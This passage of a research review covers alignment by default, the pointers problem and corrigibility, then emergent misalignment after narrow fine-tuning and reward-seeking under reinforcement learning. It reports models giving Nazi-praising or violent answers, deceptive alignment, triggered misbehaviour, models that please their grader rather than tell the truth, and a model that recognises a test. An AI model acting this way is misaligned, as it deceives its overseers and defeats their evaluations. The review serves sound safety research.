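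A second stage of training then uses human feedback. This feedback is always a proxy, because ratings record what raters approve of, and raters sometimes approve of the wrong thing. But a model that already has an embedding of human values can predict most ratings from that embedding alone. Wentworth hopes the model will do this and never learn how raters produce their ratings. For this to work, the feedback must be good enough to single out human values but too noisy to reveal the rating process. Wentworth acknowledges that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions.

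Human values would then be a kind of shortcut, more available to the model than the rating process but less predictive of the ratings. The hope that the model will adopt them as its goal relies on the same tendency that makes image networks classify birds by their backgrounds.

Marty and colleagues' compression account can be used to estimate roughly when this shortcut would stop being worthwhile. Suppose a rule based on human values predicts 98% of the ratings correctly, and a full description of the rating process predicts all of them but takes 10,000 more bits. Correcting the first rule's errors takes about 0.14 bits per rating, so the second rule gives a shorter total description after about 71,000 ratings. If the model already has a concept of what raters approve of, the second rule might need only 100 extra bits, and the model would switch after about 700 ratings. These numbers are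 invented, but they show that both more feedback and a better understanding of people could make the hoped-for outcome less likely.

### What the 70% was about

Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that predictive training produces a simple embedding of human values and, if it does, a 10% to 20% chance that later training uses it correctly. Multiplying these gives 7% to 14%, which fits Wentworth's overall short-term estimate of about 10%. The long-term estimate was about half that, because the first aligned system would have to help design its successors, and nobody would have a sure way to check that it was aligned.

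Wentworth later said that the 70% was for a different claim, namely that the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. Wentworth has since raised the estimate for this claim to at least 85%, but remains agnostic about whether the values themselves are natural. (The original post does speak of an embedding of human values, and Wentworth agrees that it explained the distinction badly.)

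The 10% to 20% assumed that the model had an embedding of values, so this correction adds another factor, for the step from the things people care about to how much they care about each. Two people can share a concept of liberty but disagree about how much safety to give up for it. If we gave this step a 50% chance, the overall chance would be about 4% to 9%, even with the higher estimate for the inputs.

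*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (Paul de Font-Reaulx, 2025) represents each value as an outcome paired with a number for how good the person would judge it to be. People have values about far more outcomes than their actions could reveal, and many sets of values fit any given behaviour, so an AI system has to predict most of a person's values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a generative structure, which would make this easier. For example, if we know that someone values their health and believes that smoking damages it, we can predict their attitude to smoking. This supports the idea that values are fairly simple combinations of shared concepts, but a system would still need the right values to start from.

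### Proxies can be natural too

Even if human values are natural, the concepts that compete with them may be just as natural. In CoinRun, "the right-hand end of the level" is as good a natural abstraction as "the coin", because many parts of the image indicate where the end is, and knowing where it is helps to predict what comes next. "What the rater approves of" is as ordinary a concept as "what is good". A reader of *Alignment By Default* listed other things that might correlate with human values in training, including smiles, dopamine levels, presses of the reward button and money in the bank.

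The natural abstraction hypothesis does reduce the number of candidates. Neither people nor image networks seem to have a concept of "head or thumb but no other body part", so we needn't worry much about a model that pursues something like that. But the hypothesis can't tell us which of the remaining concepts a model will pursue. If the reward comes from ratings, approval predicts it at least as well as goodness does, and better whenever the raters make predictable mistakes. (Whether language models do learn to pursue reward is a question for a later section.)

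In the comments on the essay, Wentworth argued that if the intended goal is a natural abstraction, a model is less likely to end up pursuing a rough approximation of it. Evan Hubinger replied that this doesn't rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other goal behaves well in training because it expects good behaviour to serve that goal. Such a model's picture of the world includes the intended goal, and a more accurate picture makes the deception easier. Wentworth mostly agreed, but saw deception as a flaw in the training objective, since it can arise whenever people reward what looks good to them.

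Hubinger's objection seems right. Good concepts make it more likely that a model is able to pursue the intended goal precisely, but they also make it better at imitating a model that actually pursues it.

### Represented but unused

Experiments on small networks show that a model can have a concept without reliably pursuing it. The maze agent studied by Mini and colleagues tracked the cheese in 11 internal grids but often went to the top-right corner instead. The researchers tested how well they could steer the agent to a chosen square by raising a single number in one or more of these grids, at the position corresponding to that square. They used mazes without cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to the square.

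This average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At these averages, the agent would take every step of a ten-step path with probability 1.3% and 2.6%, respectively. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the agent must also have had other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner, and the agent sometimes ignored the edited location, as it did real cheese.

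The evidence from image classifiers is more encouraging. Kirichenko and colleagues showed in 2022 that retraining only a network's last layer can restore its reliance on the intended feature. Their method, deep feature reweighting, trains a new last layer on separate examples in which the unintended feature is a poor guide to the label. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) explains that this works only if ordinary training has taught the network both features and the old last layer relied too much on the wrong one.

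For example, the linear model from the section on feature preference at first relied more on 2*a*, the larger but less reliable input, than on *y*, which always matched the label. Suppose we reset its weights to zero and train it on examples in which *a* matches the label only half the time. The average product of 2*a* and the label is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so the weight on 2*a* stays at zero while the weight on *y* grows. The model has the same two inputs as before, but now relies only on the intended feature.

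Retraining the last layer doesn't always recover everything. An image network usually pools features from different parts of the picture into a single list before the last layer, which can mix the bird's features with the background's. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) therefore retrains the pooling step as well, so the network can learn which parts of the picture to weight more heavily. This worked better than deep feature reweighting, and better than retraining the last convolutional layer together with the last layer, although that adjusted far more weights. Both methods improved further when the original network had been trained with a loss designed to produce better features, so ordinary training had probably learned the intended features less well than it could have.

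These results support the third premise in one respect, because a small amount of training can change which existing feature a network uses. But the training examples have to separate the two features, so someone must already know which features to separate. The original training also shows that a network can have the intended feature and still rely on another. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' robots represented the requested object but usually reached for a different one.

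### The pointers problem

Separating birds from backgrounds is fairly easy, because we can see both. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why human values are harder. People want others to be happy, rather than just look and sound happy. But happiness is a latent variable in people's models of the world. A person's values are a function *u*(*X*), where *X* is everything in their model, including what they never observe. Their choices depend only on their estimate of *u*(*X*), given what they know.

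Suppose a person ranks possible worlds using pictures from an AI system, and one of those worlds contains a genocide in a remote country. If none of the pictures shows the genocide, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a picture shows a news report about mass graves, they rank it low. From these rankings, the system may infer that people prefer genocides that aren't reported in the news to ones that are.

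A model could instead describe its possible actions and let the person rank them. This works only if people can predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit their understanding of the world. Genetic engineering, for example, would not have fit a premodern thinker's. Behaviour can't reveal every value either. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so no choice shows how much they care.

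Some latent variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, a person might want ghosts to be happy. A system that uses this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a system that uses a better model may have nothing that can replace the ghosts in *u*.

If the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, as Wentworth claims, then even a system with a very different model of the world should have variables that correspond to "tree" and "person". That would solve part of the problem. But it wouldn't help with values about things that don't exist, such as ghosts, and it doesn't show how to make training select the right variables.

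*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) adds that even a perfect model of human judgement wouldn't be enough. If a system searches for the options that people would rate most highly, it will find options that look good to them but may not be good. This matters more in a wide search, because the top-rated option is likely to be overrated. If true value and rating error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of the top-rated option's apparent advantage is error. If the errors are occasionally enormous, nearly all of the advantage may be error.

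### Are values and corrigibility natural targets?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, doubts the second premise. He wrote in 2022 that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that most of their disagreement came from Yudkowsky's rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth put the probability that Yudkowsky was right about this at 10% to 20%, and thought that if he was, near-certain doom was a reasonable conclusion.

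Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the 2022 statement. It accepted that AI systems may share our concepts for predicting the natural world, such as "electron", but expected more differences in concepts related to actions. The largest differences would be in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand" is an example, because an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility heavily reflective. (Corrigibility is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.)

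In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Lucius Bushnaq replied that human behaviour depends on what goes on inside people, so a system that predicts people well should represent their values, however it works internally. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would lack the concept of human values. That concept may not be natural in the sense that any intelligent species would form it, but the hopeful argument requires only that a system that studies people would form it. But Bushnaq also saw little reason to expect the system's own values to resemble the ones it represents.

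Another commenter objected that people's choices often conflict with the values they profess. Bushnaq answered that a good predictor would represent both, along with the values people would have if they were more consistent. That seems plausible, but the model would then have several concepts of "human values", and training could make any of them its goal. Daniel Kokotajlo asked why Yudkowsky's argument wouldn't also apply to two people, since their brains differ too. The natural answer is that people's brains differ much less from each other, but nobody in the discussion established how large a difference would be too large.

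*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that corrigibility is not an easier target, even though a corrigible system could leave difficult questions about values to people. A corrigible AI should be able to inform its supervisors without manipulating them into changing their minds, but true information can also change what people want. People distinguish informing from manipulating by asking whether a decision came from someone's own free will. The essay argues that this picture of free will is mistaken, because every decision has earlier causes, and that a sufficiently capable AI would probably abandon it.

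It then reviews several attempts to define manipulation without relying on free will, and finds problems with all of them:

- Comparing what people want with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing would penalise good advice.
- Minimising the AI's impact has the same problem, since good advice can also have a large impact.
- An AI that doesn't care what people end up believing would be bad at explaining anything difficult.
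- Treating people as agents when we can predict their aims but not their methods doesn't rule out brainwashing, because a brainwashed person may still make clever plans.

This argument is strong evidence that nobody has a precise definition of manipulation, but weaker evidence that a capable AI would lose the concept. The AI could know that decisions have causes and still predict which conversations people would call manipulative, just as it could predict other human judgements. The author considers relying on such predictions but worries that an AI could gradually change the judgements themselves. *Simplifying Corrigibility* responds to this kind of pessimism by narrowing what corrigibility has to include. It argues that only not resisting shutdown is "anti-natural", and that caution when exploring, which people often include in corrigibility, can be expressed as an ordinary ranking of outcomes.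 This narrower version is easier to define, though it wouldn't prevent every kind of manipulation.

Yudkowsky's other concern is about the third and fourth premises. Even if an AI has a concept that corresponds to the intended goal, Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably make that concept the AI's goal, and suspects that this accounts for more of the disagreement. Wentworth, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether AI systems will share our concepts, replied that they probably agree on this point, and that the hope lies in other approaches, such as finding the search process inside a trained system and giving it a new target. The edits to the maze agent are a small and only partly successful example of this.

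### Correct answers are not enough

Friedl and colleagues prove a related result for honesty. They study eliciting latent knowledge, which means training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers can't check. They grant the first premise in full by assuming that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so there is no need to translate between their concepts.

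In one example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. An honest model gives the answer it estimates is most likely to be correct, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer it predicts the engineer will consider correct.

| Code | Stage | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Training | Correct | Correct | Correct |
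| Has an obvious bug | Training | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a well-hidden bug | Deployment | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

This is the red-and-round problem, which Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity. It occurs when two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation.

Their impossibility theorem applies this to honesty. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An evaluation simulator then answers every training question correctly, so it does as well there as an honest model, but it repeats the evaluator's mistakes elsewhere. A training method that might return either model can't guarantee an honest one.

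Mistakes during training make the problem worse if the agent can learn to predict them. Suppose that 2% of the training examples contain a subtle bug that the model can recognise but the engineer misses 90% of the time, and that the engineer judges all other code correctly. An honest model agrees with the engineer on 98.2% of examples, and an evaluation simulator on 99.8%. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every optimal agent in such a case is an evaluation simulator. If the engineer missed the bug only 30% of the time, the truth would still be the best prediction of the engineer's verdict, so honesty would remain optimal.

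Wentworth hopes that the model never learns how the ratings arise. When the mistakes are predictable, this can happen only if training stops short of the optimum. In our example, the honest model loses only 1.6 percentage points, so imperfect training might leave it unchanged, but the theorem shows that better optimisation would work against it.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty, but it doesn't guarantee honesty because it may reward something else equally.

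The theorem leaves developers several options. They can sometimes make hidden facts observable, as Johann Galle did in 1846 when he found Neptune with a telescope after other astronomers had inferred its position. This removes some of the evaluator's mistakes, though probably never all of them. Developers could also base feedback on the model's internal activity as well as its answers, a case the theorem doesn't cover. They would need a reliable way to find the model's beliefs, but a probe that predicts the truth accurately may not show what the model's answers depend on.

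The theorem also doesn't apply if training favours honest agents over evaluation simulators. It assumes that, for all the developers know, training might return either, and it assigns no probability to either outcome. Real training has inductive biases, and a bias towards simplicity might favour honesty. An honest model only has to report its own best guess, while an evaluation simulator also has to work out what the evaluator believes. But a language model learns a lot about what people believe before anyone trains it to answer questions, which could make the evaluator's view as easy for it to report as its own.

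## Along which features do language models generalise after narrow fine-tuning?

The hopeful argument in the previous section depends on the assumption that further training attaches behaviour to concepts a model already has. Research on language models partly supports this assumption, but the concept is often broader than the training examples, or different from the one the developers intended.

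One of two early cases from Shah and colleagues involves Gopher, a language model that learned its task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Each example contained exactly two unknown variables, so the examples fit at least three rules: ask two questions, ask about every unknown, or ask at least one question. Gopher asked the right number of questions about expressions with one or three unknowns, which rules out "ask two questions". It went wrong only when there were no unknowns, where it asked questions such as "What's 6?" even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

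In the other case, InstructGPT gave advice on how to steal from a grocery store. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make InstructGPT, had responded to the same question with a list of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer questions, but Shah and colleagues suspect that it included too few harmful ones for the model to learn when not to answer.

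### From insecure code to harmful advice

Gopher was given good examples, but since 2025 much of the research has looked at fine-tuning on bad ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that started this work. OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with uncommented code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests. When asked ordinary questions unrelated to code, it also sometimes praised Nazi ideology, gave violent advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning was about 50%. Broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning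 on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model generalises along the assistant's apparent intent rather than the content of the code.

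Many other training sets have similar effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. All eight sets caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtle mistakes caused slightly more than obvious ones. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. It became misaligned too, although a numerical reward contains much less information than a written answer.

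The training examples needn't look harmful to cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues used number sequences from a model that they had told to be evil, and left that instruction out of the training data. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which describes an effect known as *subliminal learning*, reports that number sequences from a misaligned model could cause misalignment even after the researchers had removed 34 numbers with bad associations.

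### What bad examples leave open

A small calculation shows how training on narrow examples can have a broad effect. Suppose a learner scores how harmful its answer should be as *w*₁ × request + *w*₂ × code, where "request" is 1 for every request and "code" is 1 for requests about code and 0 for all others. We train it to score 1 on coding requests. As with red and round, both weights start at zero and end at ½, so a question about cooking scores ½.

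If we also train on harmless answers to questions about other subjects, with a target of 0, training ends with *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1. The cooking question now scores 0, but a cooking question that looks somewhat like a coding request, with a second feature of 0.5, still scores 0.5.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations, the model gave aligned answers to the standard questions, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. It gave misaligned answers to the same questions when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) shared some elements with the insecure-code data, so ordinary tests without such a prompt would have missed the misalignment.

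The calculation treats the two features as equally available. It doesn't explain why the broad feature has so much influence in real models, and researchers disagree about the reason.

### An easier solution

Perhaps general misbehaviour is easier to learn than misbehaviour on one subject. To misbehave only when writing code, a model has to change its behaviour there and keep it the same everywhere else. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main argument for this view, by Soligo and colleagues: the general solution reaches a lower training loss, is more stable, and has more influence on how a model predicts the kind of text it saw in pretraining.

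Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose a related mechanism in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. Networks encode more features than they can represent separately, so the features overlap, and strengthening one also strengthens those that overlap with it. Narrow training will therefore strengthen harmful features if they overlap with the ones it targets. This is close to the inner-product rule from the section on feature preference.

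Gradients provide some direct evidence. Reddy and colleagues compared the changes that single training examples would make to a model with the changes that unrelated harmful answers would make. Given a random example of insecure code and one of secure code, the insecure example's change was more similar to those from the harmful answers 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, where chance is 50%. Both models were already misaligned, so these figures don't show that the connection between insecure code and harmful answers existed before fine-tuning.

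Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured the first training step of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational framing, by about 7% of the push they had in common, but ordinary chat pushed it harder than either. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. At this scale, the educational framing, which had been the strongest evidence for the role of "intent", did not work as it had in GPT-4o.

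### A character from pretraining

Wang and colleagues give a different explanation, in which the feature the model generalises along is a persona. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, including unpleasant ones. Bad advice is more probable when the model writes as an unpleasant character, so training on bad advice strengthens that character. The character's other habits then appear in answers on other subjects.

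To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million components and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One component responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activity made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity made them less misaligned. Several other components with similar effects responded to sarcasm. Some of the reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning after training on a grader that rewarded wrong answers.

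Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the frozen model the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. These differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects.

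Nadaf then removed the shared structure from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random structure of the same size changed nothing. Adding the structure to a model with no harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) similarly cut misalignment by up to 95% by discouraging a model from strengthening a fixed set of internal features.

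This is good evidence that the structure helps cause the behaviour. It's weaker evidence that the structure accounts for the behaviour's breadth, because Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show that the structure came from pretraining.

### Not one persona, and not one direction

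If the model simply became an evil character, we might expect it to behave badly on all subjects alike. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it does not. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. Prompts closer to the training data later drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. (They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and chose the layer with the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.)

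The form of the training data mattered as well as its subject. Li and colleagues compared the same content written as advice and as code, and found that the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. They also questioned whether all these models share one direction of misbehaviour. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were very similar (cosine 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

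Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. Their main evidence is that models told to be evil showed no such relation with distance on average. But the average correlation of −0.08 combines four models whose correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, so distance did matter for two of them, in opposite directions. A persona could also become active mainly when a prompt resembles the training data. The results are strong evidence against a single evil character that appears whatever the prompt, but not against personas as features that some prompts activate more than others.

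### Has the model lost its safety training?

The third explanation is that narrow fine-tuning mostly undoes earlier training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that such fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment, which would let older tendencies return.

This can't be the whole explanation, because models without safety training become misaligned too. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and found about as much emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained, although they had to embed their questions in a programming task because the model answered everything with code. The models they trained on insecure code also still refused most openly harmful requests, and models trained to accept such requests did not become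 broadly misaligned.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion by comparing models' scores on individual questions. On a question about gender roles, a pretrained Qwen model averaged 78 out of 100 for harmlessness, while the version fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 99. On a question about making money quickly, in the form of a Python template, the pretrained model averaged 96 and the fine-tuned one 74. So the fine-tuned model had not simply returned to its pretrained behaviour. Across larger sets of questions, the two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.3, so lost training may have made a modest contribution.

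Damage to earlier training may also explain why fine-tuning on good data can have bad effects. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some.

### Training loss, learning schedules and prior activity

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain emergent misalignment through ordinary properties of training. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them.

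In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell. One dataset may therefore seem more harmful than another just because the model learned it more thoroughly.

The researchers then looked for a solution that fits the bad examples equally well but leaves other behaviour alone. They varied the learning schedule, which controls how the size of the training steps changes over time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports 29 schedules, all for one Qwen model and one dataset of risky financial advice. The researchers calculated the difference in alignment score for every pair of runs in which one run had both a lower loss and a higher alignment score than the other. A large difference would suggest that some schedule had led to a narrower solution.

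| Test questions | Number | Largest difference (out of 100) | Correlation of loss with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 24 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 0.42 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Questions about harm | 24 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The differences shrank as the number of questions grew, so most of the apparent success on 24 questions was probably noise. Picking the largest of many differences makes such noise look important. The schedules seem to have led to much the same solution, or to different ones with the same problem. This agrees with the claim that the broad solution is easy to find, but it doesn't show that narrow ones are rare, because the researchers changed only the schedule and never penalised the model for changing its answers on other subjects.

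The researchers next tested whether a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions would later draw harmful answers. They recorded its activity on each test prompt, measured that activity along 150 random directions, and fitted a linear model to predict the later harmlessness scores from these measurements. On held-out questions, the linear model explained roughly 20% to 50% of the variance. In one typical case, the prediction error fell from 26.5 points to 19.7. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the questions, the predictions became useless.

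The pretrained model's activity worked about as well for this as the instruction-trained model's, so pretraining must already produce much of the relevant structure. But this kind of correlation doesn't show which property of the prompts matters. The subject may be part of what matters, since a model trained on bad financial advice will give worse answers about money.

The paper's last experiment, which comes closest to identifying a mechanism, measured how fine-tuning changed the model's activity on each prompt. The 128 main directions of change on the training prompts reconstructed the change on a test prompt quite well, with a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9. Test prompts whose activity before fine-tuning overlapped more with that of the training prompts also shifted in more similar directions. In a middle layer, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction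 quality, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions.

The inner-product rule predicts this pattern, which also fits Li and colleagues' finding about distance. The relation was much weaker in the final layer, at 26%, and when the researchers averaged over the whole prompt instead of using its last token. They studied only three combinations of model, training data and questions, all with Qwen models. A similar shift is not necessarily harmful, because the training answers determine what kind of change spreads and the prompts determine how far.

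### How much misalignment is there?

Most studies use the original test. A language model acts as judge and scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least about 50. Almost every part of this procedure affects the result:

- The choice of questions matters a great deal. Nadaf notes that the original 20% comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a list of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.
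- Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which a different judge or threshold substantially changed the rate for identical answers. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so the rate largely depended on how often it gave one of them.
- Li and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. That may be enough for averages, but single scores are unreliable.
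- Asking for answers as JSON or Python raised the rate in Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o model.

Prompt length explains much of a dispute about interleaving, which means mixing benign examples into the harmful training data. In one series of runs in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér and colleagues, 2025), raising the share of benign data from 1% to 5% reduced misalignment from about 30% to about 3%. But Wang and colleagues still found mild misalignment when three quarters of the health advice was correct.

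*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigated such disagreements with Qwen models of two sizes. No single property of the benign data explained them. Much of the difference came from the test, because the standard questions are short and longer ones gave substantially different rates of misalignment. The paper also identified a region of the model's internal activity that predicted whether a set of benign examples would prevent misalignment. Rewriting benign examples so that they fell inside it substantially reduced misalignment. Where benign data lies relative to the harmful data may therefore matter, as well as how much of it there is.

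A single rate also conceals what kind of harm a model does. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

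Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Here *r* and *r*′ are the rates of a behaviour before and after fine-tuning. For example, if a model deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning, a Δ of 0.425 means the rate rises to 77%.

The standard rate predicted the average change well, with a correlation of 0.84. But two fine-tuned models with the same rate typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, four times what chance variation in the questions would produce. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18, although the resulting models had an average standard rate of zero.

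Lost capability can look like misalignment, because a model that has lost factual knowledge will give more false answers. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, had an average Δ of 0.565 but also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability but had a Δ of only 0.217, so lost ability can't explain all of the difference between them. At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, with a Δ of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA had little effect on its unusual architecture, which uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The result may therefore reflect the fine-tuning method more than the model's resistance to bad data.

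### Is this goal misgeneralisation?

Generalisation after narrow fine-tuning usually isn't goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, because goal misgeneralisation requires correct feedback. If flawed examples enter a training set by accident, the feedback is wrong, as in specification gaming.

The case is less clear when researchers deliberately train a model to write insecure code. Every training example is then correct by their standard, and they may want the model to behave normally on other subjects, but the training score doesn't cover those. We could extend the score to them as either "write insecure code and otherwise be helpful" or "be harmful". Under the second, harmful behaviour on other subjects would be a correct generalisation.

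The behaviour also lacks a clear goal. Betley and colleagues call it "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and for this reason distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. Only one in five of their GPT-4o model's answers was misaligned, even on the selected questions. A system competently pursuing harm would probably be more consistent, or at least more selective about when to cause it. A habit of continuing text as a certain kind of character would explains the answers at least as well as a goal does.

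Even so, the underlying problem is the same as in the red-and-round room, since the examples fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. These experiments also show that the broad rule can cover almost any subject, which would be hard to guess from a list of coding tasks.

Models sometimes generalise along a narrower feature, however. The experiments in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) included a trigger in the harmful training examples. A Qwen model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. The training data had no benign examples to show that the trigger mattered, so "misbehave" and the narrower "misbehave after the trigger" fit the data equally well.

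## Does reinforcement learning teach language models to pursue reward itself?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader scores its answers. The grader may be automatic tests, a second model or a person. A model is reward-seeking if it acts to get a high score from whatever grader is used, rather than to do what the score was meant to measure.

"What the grader rewards" is an unusual feature because it goes along with reward in every environment, however different the tasks are. Goals tied to one kind of task don't have this property:

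| Environment | "Make the program work" | "Find the right number" | "Summarise faithfully" | "Please the grader" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | earns reward | no use | no use | earns reward |
| Arithmetic | no use | earns reward | no use | earns reward |
| Summaries | no use | no use | earns reward | earns reward |

"Do what the developers intend" would also earn the reward in all three environments, provided that every grader is accurate. The red-and-round room posed the same problem, but its designers could separate the two rules by adding a red square. Here, nobody can add a training task in which pleasing the grader earns less than some other goal, because the grader determines the reward. If the grader makes predictable mistakes, the two goals lead to different behaviour, but pleasing the grader then earns more than doing what the developers intend, as it did for the evaluation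 simulator in Friedl and colleagues' example.

Learning to please the grader is goal misgeneralisation if all the rewards were correct. If some were wrong, specification gaming also contributed.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, but the two should behave differently if they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore set out to change o3's beliefs.

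The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers describing a world in which the preferences were real. These documents covered only what each party preferred. They never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might then have copied the behaviour. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but capable models may recognise this as a test. When a prompt set the grader's preference against the users', GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code that the users preferred.

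Most of the preferences were about harmless style choices in programming, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list with a loop or in one expression (a "comprehension").

An early experiment gave misleading results because its documents described only one party's preference. The researchers trained a copy of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The copy inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and started to write comprehensions. Similarly, a model might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users want it too.

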